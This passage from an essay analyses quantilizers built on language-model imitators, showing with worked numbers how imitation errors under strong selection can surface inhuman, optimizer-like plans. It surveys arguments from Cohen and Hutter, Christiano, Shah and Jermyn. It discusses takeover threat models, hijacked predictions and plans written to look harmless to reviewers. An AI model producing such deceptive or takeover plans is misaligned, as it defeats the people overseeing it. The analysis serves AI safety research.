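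### Selecting for errors in the uncertainty estimate

A pessimistic probability is also an estimate, and selection can concentrate its errors. Suppose 1,000 inhuman actions outscore everything people do. Each of three imitators has a one-in-ten chance of mistakenly giving any one of these actions a probability of 0.01%, and otherwise gives it zero. Each imitator then has an excess mass of about 1%. If their mistakes are independent, all three make the mistake on a given action one time in 1,000, so about one of the 1,000 actions still has a nonzero probability after taking the minimum of the three.

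The excess mass falls from 1% to 0.01%, which cuts the share of errors in a 0.01-quantilizer's output from 100% to 1%. But a 0.0001-quantilizer would still take the surviving action every time. With three imitators, the developer can therefore select about 100 times as hard before errors fill the output again, and a fourth would add another factor of ten. Shared errors limit this gain. If a tenth of each imitator's excess mass lies on inhuman actions that all of them overstate, 0.1% always remains, and it fills the output of a 0.001-quantilizer however many imitators there are.

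L(a) therefore has to be low enough for every action, not just for most. If the estimate is low enough for 99% of those 1,000 actions, about ten exceptions remain, and selecting by U picks them out. The guarantee for the pessimistic Bayesian imitator is stronger because it covers all actions at once, so with probability 1 − δ there are no exceptions.

Ordinary measures of fit may not reveal such exceptions. When Yu and colleagues enlarged the small network in their caution method, it predicted the reward model's activations much better, with a loss of 0.127 instead of 0.24 to 0.28. But accuracy with 512 samples was slightly lower, at 78% to 80% instead of 81% to 82%. They explain that the larger network also predicted activations well for unfamiliar answers, so its errors no longer identified them. The differences in accuracy are small, and 512 samples is mild selection. An optimizer that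 could follow the gradients of both the score and the uncertainty estimate would be a much harder test, because it could search directly for actions that score well and wrongly look familiar.

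## Does exploitable error turn quantilization into ordinary optimization?

An unrestricted optimizer considers every possible action and takes the one with the highest U. Developers would use a quantilizer to avoid that action, so errors in the imitator would defeat its purpose if they led it there anyway. The argument that they would has four premises:

1. The imitator M gives noticeable probability to actions that people would never take.
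2. These actions include the one an unrestricted optimizer would choose.
3. That action ranks in the top fraction q of the imitator's output.
4. Its probability under M is at least comparable to q.

If all four hold, the quantilizer will often do what the optimizer does.

For a small enough q, quantilizing any language model becomes ordinary optimization. Carey notes that as q approaches zero, a quantilizer picks the best action in the support of its base distribution (the actions with a probability above zero). For human behaviour, that is the highest-scoring thing anyone would ever do. A language model gives every string of text some probability, so its support includes everything that an optimizer writing text could choose. But a single 500-token plan can have a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and nobody will use a q that small, so the argument is only interesting if it holds for values of q that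 a developer might use.

### The chance of selecting the optimizer's choice

A quantilizer selects an action a with probability at most M(a)/q. Suppose people would choose some plan once in a billion times, the imitator gives it a probability of 0.0001, and U ranks it first. The table shows how often each system takes the plan.

| q | Quantilizer with a perfect imitator | Quantilizer with this imitator | Unrestricted optimizer |
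|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000001% | 0.1% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.0001% | 10% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.001% | 100% | 100% |

At q = 0.001, the imitator's error makes the plan 100,000 times as likely as it would be with a perfect imitator, so the guarantee relative to people no longer holds. The quantilizer still does something else nine times out of ten, whereas an optimizer would always choose the plan. This is less reassuring if the system runs often. Over 22 independent runs, the chance of taking the plan at least once is 90%, compared with 0.002% for a perfect imitator. If the plan is irreversible, using this quantilizer instead of an optimizer only delays the plan briefly.

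The example also shows that a quantilizer can act like an optimizer without any error in the imitator, as the one working from real restaurant owners does at q = 0.01. An imitator's error matters when it raises the probability of the optimizer's choice from far below q to near or above q.

The premise about ranking adds almost nothing, since no action can outrank the optimizer's choice if both systems use the same U. A designer could make the premise false by discarding the top of the ranking. LessWrong's *Quantilization* index page lists a 2023 question about why quantilizers don't do this. In the example, discarding the top 0.01% of the imitator's output would remove the dangerous plan. But the designer would have to know roughly how much probability the dangerous plans have. If they have 1% in total, discarding the top 0.01% leaves 99% of them, now at the top of the ranking. With a perfect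 imitator, the same cut would discard the best human ideas.

So the argument depends mostly on the claim that M(a) is comparable to q. Another post on LessWrong's list helps show how demanding this is. It claims that a quantilizer is equivalent to an optimizer with limited output. Specifically, if the base distribution is random actions, a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ does about as well as an optimizer that can specify only n bits. A reply extends the idea to imitators, comparing choosing the best of four samples to letting an optimizer send two bits, which pick one of four random seeds for the imitator.

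On this accounting, best-of-1,000 selection supplies about 10 bits. Specifying an arbitrary 500-token plan from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 8,300 bits, so the imitator has to supply nearly all of the plan. This comparison exaggerates the difficulty of reaching the optimizer's plan, because the quantilizer only needs a plan that does essentially the same thing. If O is the set of all such plans, the chance of selecting one is at most M(O)/q, and M(O) can be far larger than the probability of any one wording.

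### Three regimes

The size of q relative to the excess mass δ determines how much of the output can be error, and its size relative to M(O) determines how much can be what an optimizer would choose. The thresholds δ and M(O) may be far apart.

Suppose δ is 0.01 and every erroneous action outscores everything people do, with the plans in O ranked first. The last two columns of the table are for two imitators, one with half of its excess mass on plans in O and the other with only a millionth of it there.

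| q | Share of errors in the output | Share in O, if half the errors are | Share in O, if one error in a million is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 5% | 0.00001% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 50% | 0.0001% |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 100% | 0.01% |
| 0.00000001 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When q is far above δ, the quantilizer behaves much like one working from real people. Imitation error can raise the probability of any kind of outcome by at most δ/q, which is two percentage points at q = 0.5. That is a small change in ordinary behaviour, but an increase of two percentage points in the chance of catastrophe would be disastrous.

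When q is close to δ, the output could contain no errors or nothing else, depending on how the errors score.

When q is far below δ and the errors rank at the top, the selected outputs no longer include any human behaviour. The system is then a quantilizer whose base distribution is the imitator's errors, and it keeps the top q/δ of them. With δ = 0.01 and q = 0.0001, it keeps the top hundredth. It still chooses at random among these, and becomes an optimizer only when q falls to about M(O). In the last column, that value of q is a million times smaller than the value at which errors fill the output.

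The best reply to the argument is that output made wholly of errors is still a random draw and need not contain the optimizer's choice. *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introduction for general readers, makes a similar case, saying that quantilizers pick from many mild actions and very few extreme ones. With an imitator, however, selection may have removed the mild actions.

A random choice among high-scoring errors may also be no safer than the optimizer's choice. MIRI considers what follows if very capable systems have a default incentive to seize control of resources, because resources help with almost any goal, but it doesn't assert that they have this incentive. Suppose the restaurant's imitator proposes 1,000 equally likely inhuman plans, and 900 of them begin by taking over the review website. A quantilizer choosing at random among them picks any particular plan 0.1% of the time,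 but it takes over the website 90% of the time. Someone worried about takeovers should count all 900 plans as members of O. Nobody has shown that an imitator's high-scoring errors resemble one another in this way.

### Would an imitator propose the optimizer's plan?

Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* gives the most direct argument that exploitable error would not turn quantilization into ordinary optimization, at least for the worst plans. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would then accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and allowed extinction would therefore be easy to distinguish from any person, which would make it an extremely poor imitation, and an advanced imitator should imitate people well.

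This is convincing for a single draw, but much less so after selection. An imitator that proposes a takeover in one of every million plans can still have an excellent log loss, and someone who read a few thousand of its plans would probably not see a takeover. If U ranks takeover plans highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.000001 will choose one every time.

Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that an imitator would be dangerous even without selection. One, which they attribute to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, starts from the fact that predicting well sometimes requires deciding what to think about. Those decisions serve the goal of accurate prediction, and most goals are easier to achieve with control over the world's resources. So the part of the imitator that directs its attention might try to take control of them.

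They reply that this part would first have to believe that its decisions affect the outside world. Until then, its decisions have only affected a computation. A model of the consequences that covers only that computation explains all of its past experience, and is simpler than one that also describes how the computation could affect the Earth. By Occam's razor, this part should adopt the simpler model and never consider a takeover.

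Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offers another argument, which he considers possibly correct rather than likely. A predictor that gives weight to many explanations of its data might include one in which intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting the data. These beings could copy human behaviour faithfully for a long time and then insert a well-timed "mistake" that served their own interests. This explanation fits the data only if the beings happened to choose our world from a range of worlds worth influencing. Cohen and Hutter answer that the predictor could just as well use a simpler explanation, in which the data come from a world in that range and no beings chose it.

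Both replies concern which explanation is simpler, so they make a hijacked prediction less probable without ruling it out. If the explanation involving the beings is 40 bits longer than the other explanation, an ideal Bayesian predictor gives it about a trillionth of the other's weight, and a 0.001-quantilizer can raise that to at most about a billionth. If it is only 10 bits longer, the same quantilizer might follow it almost every time. Cohen and Hutter can show that plain imitation is probably safe without settling the number of bits, but anyone who wants to select from the imitator needs to settle it.

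A hijacked prediction wouldn't be ordinary optimization of U either, because the hijacker has its own goals. The prediction survives selection only if it scores well, as the deceptive AI posing as a biologist would. The result could be worse than maximizing U, but adding up such cases doesn't show that the quantilizer has started to maximize U. The simplicity argument of Cohen, Bengio and colleagues is more relevant because it concerns the policy of maximizing U. However, it applies to an ideal predictor and doesn't establish how large the probability is.

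If U is a learned reward model, the optimizer may choose something very unlike anything an imitator would write, such as a meaningless string that happens to get an enormous score. If 20 of the string's tokens each have a one-in-a-thousand chance under the imitator, those tokens alone bring its probability down to 10⁻⁶⁰. An optimizer with access to the reward model's weights might find the string, but a quantilizer almost certainly wouldn't.

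The same limit applies to solutions people want. If the Sudoku imitator from *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* succeeds once in a million attempts, a 0.001-quantilizer solves the puzzle 0.1% of the time, while an optimizer solves it every time. This gap makes it hard to call the quantilizer an optimizer, even when most of its output is error.

### Incoherent errors and limited samples

Many of an imitator's errors are too incoherent for an optimizer to choose, but selection tends to remove those and leave the coherent ones. Suppose δ is 0.01 and one error in a thousand is a coherent plan that outscores everything people do. Coherent errors then have a total probability of 0.00001, so they make up 1% of the output at q = 0.001 and all of it at q = 0.00001. If every error were such a plan, errors would make up all of the output at q = 0.01. Because most errors are incoherent, the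 developer can select up to a thousand times as hard before that happens.

Best-of-n also can't select a plan that isn't among its samples. If the plans in O have a total probability of one in 100 million, best-of-1,000 has a 0.001% chance of drawing one.

That protection is weaker for a widely used system than for a single run. A million runs of best-of-1,000 draw a billion samples, which should include about ten plans from O. If U ranks them first, the system will carry out all ten. Repeated rounds of selection and retraining, or a search with access to the model's weights, can also reach plans that a single batch would miss.

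Prompting is another way to reach rare outputs. In a short forum note, Carey suggests thinking of a prompted language model as a quantilizer already, with q equal to the probability that a person would write the prompt. Since any particular prompt is very improbable, he concludes that any guarantee is very weak. If a prompt has a probability of one in a trillion among all texts, a completion can be up to a trillion times as common after that prompt as in human writing overall, and choosing the best of 1,000 completions can multiply that by up to 1,000.

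This way of counting is too harsh for an ordinary prompt. If a developer asks for a recipe, the output should be compared with what people write when asked for one, and those recipes are mostly harmless however improbable the exact request was. A prompt that asks for something unusual is more worrying. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers adding "extremely capable" to the description of the good person whom the model should imitate. This should produce better plans, but it also raises the odds of bad outcomes even before any selection by U. Few real people fit the description, so the model has little data about what they would do.

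### How hard can a developer select?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, is among the more optimistic writers on this question. He suggests quantilizing whole plans instead of separate actions. A one-millionth quantilizer could deliberately choose an unintended consequence only if a human had a one-in-a-million chance of causing it. He thinks this quite plausibly excludes really bad outcomes.

With an imitator, M only has to give the consequence a one-in-a-million chance. Shah's reading survives if M(O) is far below a millionth for every disastrous kind of plan, which requires much more than people hardly ever choosing such plans. He describes quantilization as an amplification of human behaviour that limits how far the result can move away from alignment. He says that developers can't repeat it to get unlimited capability, and he doesn't claim that it solves alignment. He also mentions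 settings in which a person can notice and correct problems with a plan before anyone carries it out. Such a review would stop a crude takeover plan, but probably not one written to look harmless.

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn is more pessimistic. He argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful, and vice versa. Part of the danger exists even with a perfect imitator. A brilliant biologist might invent something very useful that also makes engineered pandemics more likely, and stronger selection finds more brilliant biologists. Inhuman outputs add to this danger as selection gets stronger. Taylor's paper describes a "targeted impact" method meant to avoid the trade-off, but Jermyn couldn't see how it differed from ordinary quantilization.

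Jermyn's claim fits the upper bound on harm, which grows as 1/q, but it doesn't hold for every imitator, since mild selection can raise the quality of the output while removing garbled errors. A quantilizer is most useful when some actions are both fairly common among people and much better than average, because a developer can then get most of the benefit with q far above δ. A commenter on his post thinks the trade-off matters less than whether the training distribution was safe, and says quantilizers should be compared with systems that aren't based on generative models.

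Another commenter suggests asking only for fairly good work and feeding the results back into the model, so that the standard for fairly good work rises gradually. The hope is that this would avoid a sudden jump from human-like behaviour to something else. Jermyn finds this somewhat better than asking directly for superhuman work, but thinks there could easily be a continuous path from an average human to a very dangerous model.

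A commenter on Byrnes's forum post *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* takes an intermediate view. The commenter thinks a quantilizer is safe when it amounts to a slightly "lucky" human imitation, but expects harder selection to produce an unaligned intelligence that picks whichever human-like behaviours serve its purposes. Even mild selection might be enough if the system quantilizes one step at a time, because steps that a person might well take individually could add up to a sequence that no person would ever carry out.

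This concern applies even if the imitator is perfect. A chess program could choose each move from those a club player might make and still play far better than any club player, because no club player would choose such good moves 40 times in a row. That is welcome in chess. But if U is flawed, a system that uses a perfect imitator over a long series of real decisions could approach the optimizer's results, even though a human might have taken each individual step.

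These views disagree less than they seem to. A slightly lucky imitation is a quantilizer with q far above δ, and Shah's one-millionth quantilizer is safe if M is accurate to well within a millionth on disastrous plans. But one forum critic of quantilizers points out that tasks such as curing cancer require unlikely actions, so a developer who needs such results can't restrict the system to likely ones. Harder tasks give developers more reason to reduce q below the level at which anyone can vouch for the imitator's accuracy.

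### Which premises hold

Theory and experiments support the claim that imitators give some probability to inhuman actions, though the best measurements come from small models and concern sentences and facts, not consequential plans. Any model that gives every text some probability also gives some to the optimizer's choice. Whether that probability is more than negligible depends on how simple the optimizer's policy is and how the imitator generalizes. If the quantilizer and the optimizer use the same U, the optimizer's choice ranks highest by definition.

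Nobody has tested whether M(O) is comparable to q for a capable imitator and a seriously harmful plan. Without that premise, the argument shows that errors can remove the human guarantee, but not that they turn the quantilizer into an ordinary optimizer.

This premise should be easier to test than most claims about imitators, because it concerns only the model, so no one needs to know how often people would choose a plan. A developer could draw a million plans, keep the best hundred, and have experts read them without carrying any out. If none of the hundred does what an unrestricted optimizer would do, the developer can be 95% confident that a single run at q = 0.0001 has less than about a 3% chance of selecting a plan that does. Showing that the chance is below one in a million would take about three million selected plans, drawn from 30 billion samples, and the experts would have to recognize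 every plan written to deceive them.
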